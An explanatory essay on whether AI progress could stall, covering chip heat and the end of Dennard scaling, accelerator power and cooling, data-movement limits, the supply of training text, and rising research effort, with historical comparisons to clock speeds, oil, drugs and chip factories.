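Heat could limit AI chips, and building more factories wouldn't solve that problem the way it can end a chip shortage. Around 2004, heat ended a 25-year rise in processors' clock speed, the number of cycles they run each second. AI accelerators now use far more power than processors did then.

### Why smaller transistors used to stay cool

A chip calculates by switching transistors on and off. Switching takes power, which ends up as heat:

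power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Capacitance is the charge a circuit needs for each volt, and frequency is how often it switches. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, calculated how a transistor would behave if its dimensions and voltage shrank by the same factor. They also built transistors a fifth of the usual size, which behaved much as they had predicted.

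Circuit dimensions have typically shrunk by a factor of 1.4 per chip generation, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). Capacitance and voltage each fall by the same factor, and the circuit can switch 1.4 times as fast. Its power is then 1/1.4 × 1/1.4² × 1.4, or about half. The circuit also takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip and power per area stays the same.

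| Change in one generation | Voltage falls, clock speeds up | Voltage fixed, clock speeds up | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.71x | 0.71x | 0.71x |
| Voltage squared | 0.51x | 1x | 1x |
| Frequency | 1.4x | 1.4x | 1x |
| Power per circuit | 0.51x | 1x | 0.71x |
| Circuits per area | 1.96x | 1.96x | 1.96x |
| Power per area | 1x | 1.96x | 1.4x |

If voltage stops falling but clock speed keeps rising, a chip's power per unit area nearly doubles each generation and rises more than sevenfold over three generations. With a fixed clock speed, it still rises by 40% each generation.

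Supply voltage stopped falling because of leakage, the current that flows through a transistor when it is off. A transistor turns on at its threshold voltage, which has to fall along with the supply voltage or the circuit becomes slow. But heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross a transistor that is off. At room temperature, leakage grows almost threefold each time the threshold drops by 26 millivolts, so lowering it by 100 millivolts could raise leakage nearly 50-fold.

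Those 26 millivolts depend on temperature, not on the transistor's size. Dennard and colleagues knew in 1974 that this part of the transistor's behavior would not scale. In principle, engineers could reduce the chip's absolute temperature by the same factor as the transistor's size, but a factor of 1.4 would mean running the chip at about −59°C instead of 27°C.

### The clock-speed plateau

Designers made the heat problem worse by raising clock speeds about twofold per generation, while faster transistors alone would have raised them 1.4-fold. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues found in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that power per area rose 30-fold, mainly because of such design changes. Supply voltage then almost stopped falling at the 130-nanometer generation, and one generation earlier in the fastest processors.

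In May 2004 Intel cancelled its next Pentium 4, code-named Tejas, and a related server chip (Burt 2004, *Intels Dual-Core Chips Bump Next-Gen Pentium 4, Xeon*). It brought forward its chips with two processors, or cores, by 12 to 18 months (R&D World, *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors*). In July it delayed a 4 GHz Pentium 4, then cancelled it on October 14 (Semiconductor Digest).

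Intel abandoned its plans for a 4 GHz Pentium, leaving its fastest chip at 3.8 GHz. Intel's clock speeds had risen more than 750-fold since 1979 (Gruener, *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*), doubling about every two and a half years. An Intel spokesman said the company could make a 4 GHz chip but needed more resources to do so in high volume (*Intel Abandons 4GHz Pentium Plans*), so the limit was partly economic.

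Single-processor performance grew more than 50% a year for 16 years, then its growth slowed sharply. But transistor counts kept rising. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* compares a 2004 Pentium 4 with an Intel chip made a decade later. The newer chip had four cores and 11 times as many transistors, and it used 88 watts instead of 115, but its top clock speed was only slightly higher.

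Several slower cores can do more work than one fast core on the same power. The National Research Council reports that a Pentium 4 was about six times as fast as Intel's older i486 would have been if built with the same transistors, but used 23 times as much power. Running 23 of the older cores would therefore take the same power as one Pentium 4 and could do nearly four times as much work, if software could divide the task between them.

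Unlike many programs, AI training can be divided among thousands of small processors, because it consists mostly of matrix multiplications. AI scaling therefore benefited as parallel computing kept growing after clock speeds levelled off.

### Where accelerators' gains came from

The speeds in the table below are Nvidia's own peak figures, in trillions of operations per second. Nvidia often advertises speeds twice as high by assuming that half the numbers in a matrix are zero, but these figures exclude that doubling. Rubin's power figures come from press reports and are for its high-power mode.

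| Chip | Watts per chip | 16-bit speed | 16-bit speed per watt | Fastest training format | Kilowatts per rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 300 | 125 | 0.4 | 16-bit: 125 | 14 |
| A100 (2020) | 400 | 312 | 0.8 | 16-bit: 312 | 26 |
| H100 (2022) | 700 | 989 | 1.4 | 8-bit: 1,979 | 41 |
| B200 (2024) | 1,200 | 2,500 | 2.1 | 4-bit: 10,000 | 120 |
| Rubin (2026) | about 2,300 | 4,000 | 1.7 | 4-bit: 35,000 | about 230 |

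The first three rack figures assume four servers with eight chips each. The last two are for racks that Nvidia designed to hold 72.

A chip's number format sets how many bits it uses for each number. Using fewer bits allows smaller circuits and reduces the data to be moved, but it also reduces precision. Nvidia claims Rubin trains 3.5 times as fast as the B200, which matches its 4-bit figures. At 16 bits, Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast, and it uses nearly twice the power.

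On Nvidia's figures, peak training speed rose 280-fold from the V100 to Rubin. The gain breaks down roughly as follows.

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Larger package, with two large dies instead of one | 2 |
| Smaller transistors, so more fit in the same area | 8 |
| More operations per transistor, from faster clocks and better design | 2 |
| Lower precision, from 16 bits to 4 | 8.75 |

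Power has no separate row because the extra transistors needed it to run. Excluding gains from lower precision, speed rose 32-fold, the product of a 7.7-fold increase in power and a 4.2-fold increase in operations per watt. Each transistor now uses about half as much power as in 2017, but eight times as many fit in the same area. Power per area has therefore risen about fourfold, whereas Dennard's rule would have kept it constant.

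Since 2017, operations per watt have grown almost 50% a year when the switch to lower-precision number formats is included, but only about 17% a year at a constant 16 bits. Lower precision can't keep providing such gains, because only two halvings remain, from 4 bits to 2 and then to 1, and models may not train well with so little precision.

Computing power at the largest site has been growing 3.3-fold a year while electrical capacity has grown 2.3-fold, so efficiency has improved about 1.4-fold a year. If efficiency improved only 1.17-fold a year and electrical capacity kept growing at the same rate, computing power would grow 2.7-fold a year, which would be a mild stall.

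### Liquid cooling and its limits

In 2011 the National Research Council called 130 watts the physical limit for air-cooling a processor. Server makers have since used much larger heat sinks and powerful fans to air-cool 700-watt H100s and 1,000-watt versions of the B200. The old limit mostly reflected the size, noise and cost that computer buyers would accept.

Air cooling becomes impractical when 72 such chips share a rack. Removing the rack's 120 kilowatts of heat takes about 10 cubic meters of air per second if the air warms by 10°C, but less than three liters of water per second for the same temperature rise. In most liquid-cooled racks, coolant flows through a metal plate on top of each chip, then passes the heat to a separate water loop, which carries it outdoors.

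Liquid cooling is limited by how easily heat gets from the silicon into the coolant. Suppose a 2,300-watt chip must stay below 90°C and the water arrives at 45°C, a temperature Nvidia says Rubin can handle. That leaves a difference of 45 degrees to drive heat out of the chip. A chip of the same size using twice the power would need a difference of 90 degrees, so the water would have to arrive at 0°C. Thinner materials between the chip and the cold plate, or channels cut into the silicon, would reduce the difference needed, but they are harder to manufacture.

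Operators can also spread chips over more racks, so cooling is unlikely to cap the computing power of a whole site. But longer distances slow communication between chips, which matters for large training runs.

### Why adding chips eventually stops helping

In each step of a training run, the chips process a batch of data and share their results to update the model's parameters, the numbers it learns. To use more chips, developers split the matrices in each step into smaller pieces.

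Multiplying two square matrices with *d* rows takes about 2*d*³ operations but moves about 3*d*² numbers to and from memory. Halving *d* cuts the arithmetic eightfold but the data movement only fourfold, so chips spend more of their time waiting for data as the matrices shrink. Communication between chips causes a similar problem.

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* (November 2024) estimates that a three-month training run becomes inefficient beyond about 2e28 FLOP. That is 40 times the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest known run. If training compute grows fivefold a year, developers would reach this limit in late 2027.

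More chips would still speed up training beyond that point. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) suggests that utilization might fall with the cube root of the number of chips, so eight times as many chips would do four times as much work. At that rate, the 2e29 FLOP run that Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* considers feasible by 2030 would need about three times as many chips as it would at full efficiency.

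Developers may be able to avoid much of that loss of efficiency. Tripling the length of a run allows a model three times as large to be trained on three times as much data, which raises the limit ninefold. A nine-month run could therefore reach nearly 2e29 FLOP efficiently. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that faster links between servers could raise the limit for a three-month run to about 1e30 FLOP. Nvidia's newer racks already connect 72 chips with fast links, compared with eight in its older servers.

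The latency limit is harder to avoid, because adding chips can't shorten a training step below its minimum time. Epoch AI assumes that a model has 120 layers and that each layer needs four rounds of calculation and communication per step. At 9 microseconds a round, one step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so at most about 1.8 billion steps fit in three months.

With 4 million tokens in each batch, the model could train on about 7e15 tokens. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, which implies a model of nearly 400 trillion parameters and a training run of about 2e31 FLOP. If training compute grew fivefold each year, developers would reach that scale in early 2032.

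Larger batches would raise both limits, up to a point. One 2024 paper found that the useful batch size grows faster than Epoch AI had assumed, which would raise the efficiency limit from 2e28 to about 3e30. Better hardware may help less, because latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other major measure of chip performance. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think better links could raise the latency limit at most 100-fold.

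All these thresholds are rough, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say their formula could be off by a factor of 10 to 100. Data movement will probably make the largest runs more expensive before 2030, but is unlikely to stop them from growing.

### Watts and efficiency as warning signs

The trend in clock speed did not indicate that a plateau was coming. In February 2002 the New York Times published Markoff (2002), *The Increase In Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing*. Even after Intel cancelled its 4 GHz chip, The Register (2004) expected the company to pass that speed in 2006.

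Power and voltage were more informative, but both had also given false alarms.

| Sign | Period | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Watts per chip rose | Early 1980s | A more efficient type of circuit, no stall |
| Voltage stayed at 5 volts | Early 1980s to mid-1990s | Clock speeds kept rising |
| Watts per chip rose | 2000 to 2004 | Clock-speed plateau |
| Voltage almost stopped falling | From about 2000 | Clock-speed plateau |
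| Watts per accelerator rose | 2017 to 2026 | No stall so far |

Rising power consumption was followed by a stall in one of three cases. The Pentium 4 went from about 55 watts at its launch in 2000 to 115 watts in 2004, so anyone who took 130 watts as the limit could see it was close. To predict a stall, they also had to know that no more efficient circuit was ready, as one had been in the 1980s. The voltage signal preceded one stall by about four years and gave one false alarm.

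Operations per watt could have looked healthy before 2004 because better transistors hid the growing inefficiency of chip designs. Excluding the gains from better transistors, doubling a processor's performance took about 3.3 times the power. That was a much clearer warning, but Intel engineers presented the underlying comparison of the i486 and Pentium 4 at a conference that ended only the day before Intel cancelled the 4 GHz chip.

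For accelerators, the best way to check for this warning sign is to compare operations per watt in the same number format. From the B200 to Rubin, operations per watt fell by about a sixth at 16 bits but rose by about 80% at 8 bits. Nvidia therefore seems to have favored the formats its customers increasingly use, rather than run into a physical limit. A lack of improvement in every format over two generations would be a much stronger warning, but it would take several years to confirm because new designs take two to three years.

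## Running out of training data

Human-written text could run short at about the same scale of training at which data movement becomes a problem. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024), an Epoch AI study, puts the text limit at about 5e28 FLOP, compared with 2e28 for data movement. Better hardware could raise the data-movement limit but can't produce more human writing, so developers would have to get more out of existing text or train on something else.

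### How much text there is

In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues estimated the supply of text from the number of internet users and how much each writes, and from counts of existing web pages. Their estimates ranged from 70 trillion to 70 quadrillion words. But developers preferred high-quality text (books, scientific papers, news and well-filtered web pages), of which there were only about 9 trillion words, or 11 trillion tokens. That stock was growing by 4% to 5% a year, while training datasets were growing by more than 50% a year, so the team expected high-quality text to run out before 2026.

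The 2024 revision moved the median date to 2028, with an 80% range of 2026 to 2032. The estimate of usable text had risen to about 300 trillion tokens (90% range 100 trillion to 1 quadrillion), although people had written little more in the meantime. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revision, gives two main reasons. Carefully filtered web pages had proved better for training than books and papers, which multiplied the estimate by five. Developers had also found they could reuse text several times, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five.

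To project demand, Villalobos and colleagues extended the past growth of datasets and averaged the result with a forecast based on training compute. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. With the usual 20 tokens per parameter, this gives:

tokens = √(20/6 × training compute)

A compute-optimal training run of 5e28 FLOP would use about 400 trillion tokens. Many developers train on more data than is compute-optimal, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. Using five times as many tokens per parameter would make the data run out about a year sooner.

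The 2022 forecast was wrong. In 2025 Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens and Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion, according to *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Both datasets are more than three times the size of the high-quality stock estimated in 2022, though they include some images or model-written text.

The 2024 forecast still looks reasonable. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* finds that datasets have been growing 2.7-fold a year, which would take them from 40 trillion tokens in April 2025 to 300 trillion in spring 2027. An alternative projection uses training compute, which would grow from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP to 5e28 FLOP in mid-2028 if it increased fivefold a year. Many leading developers keep their dataset sizes secret, so outsiders may not notice when they run out of data.

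### What a shortage would cost

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula for the loss L, given the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The other terms are the extra loss from having too small a model and too little data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published formula fitted the data poorly, partly because Hoffmann's team had rounded the constants and partly because their fitting program had stopped too early. It implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while Hoffmann's other methods gave about 20. The corrected version also gives about 20:

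L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Suppose a developer has used all 300 trillion tokens to train a model with 15 trillion parameters. With ten times the compute, it would normally make both the model and the dataset about 3.2 times larger. Without more text, it can enlarge only the model, by a factor of ten. The last column of the table shows how much compute it would need to reach the same loss if it could grow the model and dataset by the same factor.

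| Compute | Loss if both grow | Loss if only the model grows | Equivalent balanced compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 1.8404 | 1.8404 | 1x |
| 10x | 1.8326 | 1.8334 | 7x |
| 100x | 1.8274 | 1.8303 | 25x |
| 1,000x | 1.8240 | 1.8289 | 46x |
| Unlimited | 1.8172 | 1.8278 | 83x |

The differences look tiny because most of the remaining loss is unavoidable. A data shortage has little effect at first, since the first tenfold increase in compute still delivers 89% of the normal improvement. But progress would later stall severely, even if compute kept growing fivefold a year. The first three years would bring only two years' worth of normal progress, and the next three would add about seven months' worth.

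These numbers are rough, because the models behind the formula were about a thousand times smaller. Starting from Chinchilla, Hoffmann's 70-billion-parameter model, gives a similar result, in which the first tenfold increase brings 85% of the normal improvement. The formula also leaves out overfitting, in which a model learns its training text so closely that it gets worse at predicting other text. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) lists this omission among the reasons the formula breaks down when data are scarce. A very large model trained on fixed data could therefore improve less than the formula predicts.

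### Using the same text more than once

The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already assumes that developers will reuse text, so repetition only helps if they can take it further. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to find out how far. A model that went through 44 billion tokens four times had only 0.5% higher loss than one that saw 178 billion different tokens once. With more passes, the benefit fades:

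effective data = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

U is the amount of unique text and R is the number of passes after the first. Four passes over the same text are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much unique text. Sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times as much, and more passes can never raise this above 16 times.

Going from four passes to 16 would therefore stretch the supply about 2.8-fold. If compute grows fivefold a year, and model size and data grow in proportion, developers need √5, or about 2.2, times as much data each year, so the extra passes would postpone a shortage by about 15 months. In these experiments, mixing in computer code also roughly doubled the effective data, even for language tasks, but most developers already do this.

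In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) later showed that loss eventually rises if a model has too many parameters or makes too many passes over its training text, which the formula doesn't account for. They prevented this with much stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small. They also trained several models on the same text and averaged their predictions. They estimate that with unlimited compute, this combination would need 5.2 times less text than the usual method.

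That would postpone a shortage by another two years. But their main experiments used 200 million tokens, less than a millionth of the 300 trillion at issue. They expect the savings to hold with more data, but nobody has shown this at close to that scale.

### Training on text written by models

Models can easily write enough text for a training dataset. Villalobos and colleagues note that OpenAI's models were reportedly producing about 100 billion words a day in early 2024. At that rate, they would produce about 46 trillion tokens in a year, more than the datasets used to train Qwen 3 or Llama 4 Scout.

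Maintaining the quality of synthetic text is harder than producing enough of it. If each new model learns only from the output of the one before it, the text becomes more uniform and less realistic with each generation. Researchers call this model collapse. Rare material tends to disappear first. A fact that appears on average once per million sentences has about a 37% chance of being missing from a given million sentences of output, and a model trained only on those sentences can't learn it.

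In 2023, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated model collapse, in which models degrade because their output replaces human text in the training data over several generations and nobody filters out the errors. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that developers would normally add synthetic text to the human text they already have, and found no collapse when they trained models that way. Developers still have their old copies of the web, so a severe collapse is unlikely unless they are careless.

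But avoiding collapse doesn't make synthetic text as useful as new human writing. Synthetic text mostly repeats what the model has already learned, and some of the studies that Villalobos and colleagues cite found that returns fall faster when part of the data is synthetic.

Rewriting human text seems more promising than generating new text from scratch. In a test that the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported in 2025 from its work on Kimi K2, a model trained once on ten different rewrites of a text answered 29% of factual questions correctly, compared with 24% after ten passes over the original. Rewriting therefore seems to work better than repeating the same text, but it adds little new knowledge.

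### Other media, private text and paid writing

Images, video and audio could increase the public stock tenfold or more, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*. At past growth rates, the larger stock would last until 2030. This estimate depends on how much text an image or a second of video is equivalent to. Epoch AI has counted each as about 30 tokens, but nobody knows whether a model learns as much from either as from 30 tokens of good writing. Villalobos and colleagues had earlier concluded that existing images and videos were too few to prevent a shortage.

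They also estimate that social media and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens. Using all of this text would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half. Much of it is private or low quality, and rival companies control different parts of it.

Paying people to write more would be slow and expensive. By the same study's calculation, 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, which would increase the usable stock by about 30% and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Paying for data makes more sense for small amounts of specialist material, such as difficult programming problems with tests that check the solution.

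### Learning from tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning needs problems with checkable answers much more than it needs text, because the model writes its own attempts and a program checks them. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek's R1 model used tens of millions of tokens of human-written material for this stage and generated trillions of tokens of attempts from it. Developers can therefore use far more compute with very little new human text, at least in fields such as mathematics and programming.

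*Slowdown After 2028* raises the possibility that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has. It cites a 2025 experiment that compared models with and without this training. The models with reinforcement learning did better when they had only a few attempts at each problem, but the original models overtook them with more attempts, between 8 and 400 depending on the test. This suggests that the original models could already find the answers, but less reliably.

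That experiment covered short training runs with early methods, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points higher than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which suggests that reinforcement learning had not already reached its limit. However, the index can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of better initial training on text. It is also less clear how well reinforcement learning works for tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a good legal argument.

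### Why sparse models need more text

Sparse models use only some of their parameters for each token. This saves compute, but *Slowdown After 2028* argues that it would also make training text run out sooner. It cites measurements from January 2025 in which a model using one-eighth of its parameters for each token needed about three times as many tokens per active parameter as an ordinary model, and a model using 1/32 needed about six times as many.

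Meta found that about 40 tokens per parameter worked best for Llama 3, so the sparser model might need 240. A run of 4e27 FLOP would then need 400 trillion tokens, and a run of 5e28 FLOP, which the essay projects for 2028 or 2029, would need 1,400 trillion. The essay suggests that a developer might have 100 trillion tokens by then and train on them 14 times. By Muennighoff's formula, this would be equivalent to training on about 970 trillion fresh tokens, almost a third less than the larger run would need.

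The figure of 240 could be too high. Besiroglu and colleagues note other researchers' finding that models need fewer tokens per parameter when the data are better, so Llama 3's ratio may partly reflect weaker data. Better filtering could therefore reduce the demand for data as well as increase the supply. Developers can also use somewhat fewer tokens per parameter than is ideal, with little loss in performance at first.

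Recent progress is some evidence that AI developers can cope with limited data. At 240 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a training run of only about 2e27 FLOP. If growth stayed on trend, the largest runs reached that size in mid-2026, and capabilities have kept improving. But it is unclear whether any run was that large, or how sparse the largest models are.

One commenter on the essay thought repeating data might work less well than the essay assumes. Muennighoff and colleagues used less than a trillion tokens, while today's largest datasets already contain dozens of explanations of many facts. Repeating these datasets might therefore teach a model less than repeating a small one does. This is plausible, but the commenter offered no measurements.

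### What the history of oil suggests

The Star's *AI ‘gold rush’ for chatbot training data* (2024) quotes Tamay Besiroglu, one of the authors of the 2024 revision, comparing the use of text to a gold rush that depletes a finite resource. Oil is a better-documented example. In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, forecast when US oil production would peak. He drew a bell-shaped curve of annual production whose area equalled all the oil the country would ever produce. He later used a formula for this:

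annual production = k × Q × (1 − Q/T)

Q is the oil produced so far, T is the total that can ever be produced, and k is the initial growth rate. Production peaks when Q reaches half of T. Hubbert expected the peak around 1965 if the total was 150 billion barrels, and around 1970 if it was 200 billion. Production peaked in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day, and by 2008 it had fallen by almost half.

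Then companies learned to extract oil from shale cheaply enough to sell, by drilling horizontally and fracturing the rock. Geologists had long known about this oil, but Hubbert's total didn't include it. US production passed its 1970 record in 2018 and exceeded 13 million barrels a day in 2024. Hubbert's world forecast proved wrong much sooner. He expected production to peak at 12.5 billion barrels a year around 2000, but that year it was about twice as high and still rising.

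Estimates of usable text rose between 2022 and 2024 for a similar reason: better filtering turned existing web pages into good training data. Forecasting when a resource will run out therefore depends partly on forecasting how people will obtain it, which is much harder to predict.

Oil also shows that a larger stock may not delay a shortage for long. Adding a third to Hubbert's estimate of total US oil delayed his predicted production peak by only five years. Demand for text grows faster, so doubling the stock would delay a shortage by about ten months. Developers also can't count on a quick substitute, since US oil production took 48 years to pass its old record.

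Training on text doesn't use it up the way burning oil does, so running out of new text would stop datasets from growing rather than make them shrink. The likely result is a slowdown or plateau rather than a fall like the one in US oil production after 1970.

### Stock-to-use ratios and data prices as warning signs

A stock-to-use ratio compares how much of a resource is available with how much people use. Oil companies, for example, divide proved reserves, the oil they are confident they can extract profitably, by annual production. One forecast in the table relied on similar reasoning.

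| Warning | What followed |
|---|---|
| 1919: a leading government geologist says US oil could peak within three years | Production more than doubled in a decade |
| 1959 to 1969: US oil reserves fall from about 12 to 9 years of production | Peak in 1970 |
| 1980: world oil reserves cover about 30 years of production | Production grew, and reserves covered about 50 years by 2020 |
| 2022: high-quality text is less than five times the largest dataset | No stall by late 2026 |

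Only one of the four warnings came before a stall, with up to ten years' notice. The other three were false alarms because the stock grew as people found more of it or learned to use more of it. Four cases are too few to establish how often such warnings are right. The usable stock of text is now about 7.5 times the size of Llama 4 Scout's dataset, enough for two to two and a half years of growth in training datasets. This gives a fair estimate of when developers will need substitutes for new human text, but it doesn't reliably predict when progress will stall.

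Prices have been an even worse guide to future supply. Oil was cheap throughout the 1960s, and its price quadrupled only in 1973 and 1974, after US production had peaked and Arab producers had cut off exports to the US. In 2008 a price spike persuaded many people that world production had peaked, but production later grew.

Data prices are an especially poor measure of how scarce text is because most deals are secret and many reflect legal risk. Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its posts. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies.

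How developers divide their budgets between computing and data would be more informative. They spend far more on computing, and Epoch AI expects that to reverse if data become the bottleneck. A large shift towards data would be good evidence of a shortage, but companies rarely publish these figures, and spending on data would probably rise only after the shortage had begun.

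## Rising engineering effort for each step of progress

A shortage of new text would make each improvement in AI harder. Most technologies eventually become harder to improve. Many keep advancing at the same pace because people put in more effort, but they slow down when that effort can no longer grow.

### Productivity times effort

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two parts:

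growth rate = research productivity × research effort

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses Moore's law as its main example. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, while research effort rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year.

In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured effort by adding up the R&D spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then dividing it by the average income of American men with a college degree. The result is the number of skilled workers the money could have hired, even if some of it was spent on equipment. Many of the companies also researched other products, so the estimated rise in effort ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on how much of their spending is counted. Intel's own effort rose 347-fold, mostly because it started small,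 with only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment from a Washington think tank, objects to treating constant percentage growth as normal. A recent doubling adds millions of times more transistors than the first one did, so it is unsurprising that it takes more work. Measured by transistors added per unit of effort, productivity rose about 165,000-fold. This is a fair objection to the claim that researchers have become less effective, but the percentage measure is more useful for predicting a stall, because a stall is a fall in percentage growth.

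Researchers may also duplicate each other's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles their discoveries. Part of the fall in productivity would then come from duplication rather than harder problems. Even if duplication halved the effective growth in effort, productivity would still have fallen by more than 3% a year.

### What happens when effort stops growing

Suppose effort grows 7% a year and productivity falls 7% a year. The two nearly cancel out (1.07 × 0.93 = 0.995), so a technology that now doubles every two years will double about every 2.2 years in two decades. By then, it will need almost four times as much effort.

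If effort stops growing, further progress depends on why productivity was falling. Productivity might keep falling 7% a year anyway, for instance because safety requirements keep getting stricter. But if it was falling because each advance uses up some of the easier ideas, slower progress would also slow the decline. Bloom and colleagues suggest that something like this happened with chips, where rapidly growing effort may have made the remaining ideas harder to find.

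| Doubling time | At the start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort keeps growing 7% a year | 2.0 years | 2.1 years | 2.2 years |
| Effort frozen, productivity falls 7% every year | 2.0 years | 4.1 years | 8.5 years |
| Effort frozen, productivity falls only with progress | 2.0 years | 3.4 years | 4.8 years |

In both cases progress slows for decades without stopping. Before the freeze, the doubling time alone would not have revealed a problem.

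### New drugs per billion dollars

In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved in the US per billion dollars of R&D had halved about every nine years since 1950, falling around 80-fold after inflation. They called this Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. Drug companies kept approvals from collapsing by spending far more.

The objection about percentage growth doesn't apply here, because companies were paying more for each drug. Scannell and colleagues proposed four main causes. New drugs have to improve on old ones that are already good and often cheap. Regulators demand more evidence after each safety failure. Companies tended to respond to competition by hiring and spending more. They also relied too heavily on testing huge numbers of molecules against a single biological target, which often failed to predict what would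 work in patients.

The decline stopped around 2010. US regulators approved about 24 new drugs a year in the 2000s and about 50 a year from 2018 to 2024. Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues reported in 2020 that approvals per dollar had also begun to rise. They credited better genetic evidence about which targets matter, a shift towards rare diseases and cancer, and more flexible regulators. The recovery is partial, since a new drug still costs far more than it did in the 1950s and many newer drugs treat few patients. But it shows that research productivity can stop falling after 60 years of decline.

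### The price of staying at the leading edge

The cost of building an advanced chip factory has grown faster than the chip industry's revenue. Intel opened a $2 billion plant in Arizona in 2001, and TSMC's plant for 3-nanometer chips, which reached volume production in late 2022, cost about $20 billion. That was far less than the roughly $76 billion implied by Rock's law, an industry rule of thumb that the cost of a plant doubles every four years. But world chip sales grew only about fourfold in that time, so the newer plant cost about 2.4 times as large a share of the industry's revenue.

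Around two dozen companies made leading-edge logic chips in 2001. By the late 2010s only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were still trying to.

| Company | Year | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Instruments | 2007 | Stops developing its own digital processes after 45 nanometers |
| AMD | 2008 | Announces the spin-off of its factories, later GlobalFoundries |
| IBM | 2014 | Agrees to pay GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take its chip business |
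| GlobalFoundries | 2018 | Abandons its 7-nanometer process |

These companies lacked enough sales to pay for the next step. They hadn't reached a physical limit, since TSMC was already mass-producing 7-nanometer chips when GlobalFoundries gave up. Many of their customers moved to TSMC, whose larger sales helped pay for its next plant. With sales concentrated in fewer companies, those companies could keep spending more on each generation even when the industry as a whole was growing more slowly than plant costs.

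Merging the three remaining companies would at most triple the average sales available to pay for each plant. After that, spending on new plants could grow only as fast as chip sales, unless the merged company devoted a larger share of its revenue to them.

### How fast effort is growing in AI

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years, and expected a run to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Epoch AI now puts the growth at 3.5-fold a year. Poleg's chart *The price of the frontier*, based on Epoch AI's data, shows a tenfold rise between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026. At 3.5-fold a year, that rise would take less than two years. The chart probably lags because there is little data on closed models.

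In 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its R&D computing for the final training runs that produce released models. The rest went to experiments and other development. Epoch AI found that final runs also made up a minority of R&D computing spending at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai.

The best recent figures come from Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the company spent at least $1.2 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025 and at least $5.9 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly a fivefold increase. But Anthropic is growing unusually fast. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts annual growth in total computing costs at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

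Total staff at frontier AI companies also grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). This growth can't last long, because a company with 5,000 employees that tripled its staff every year would have more than 1.2 million after five years.

The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rises by about 14 points a year. If effort triples each year, each point takes three times as much effort as it did a year earlier. But part of this increase comes from how the index is scaled. With the same algorithms, a one-point gain takes about 17% more training compute, so steady gains require exponentially growing inputs even if research is going well.

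Algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less compute to reach the same performance, is a better measure for this purpose. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that it has improved about threefold a year, mostly through many small changes. They estimate that these gains, combined with better hardware (1.5-fold) and growing investment (2.5-fold), make "effective compute" grow roughly tenfold a year.

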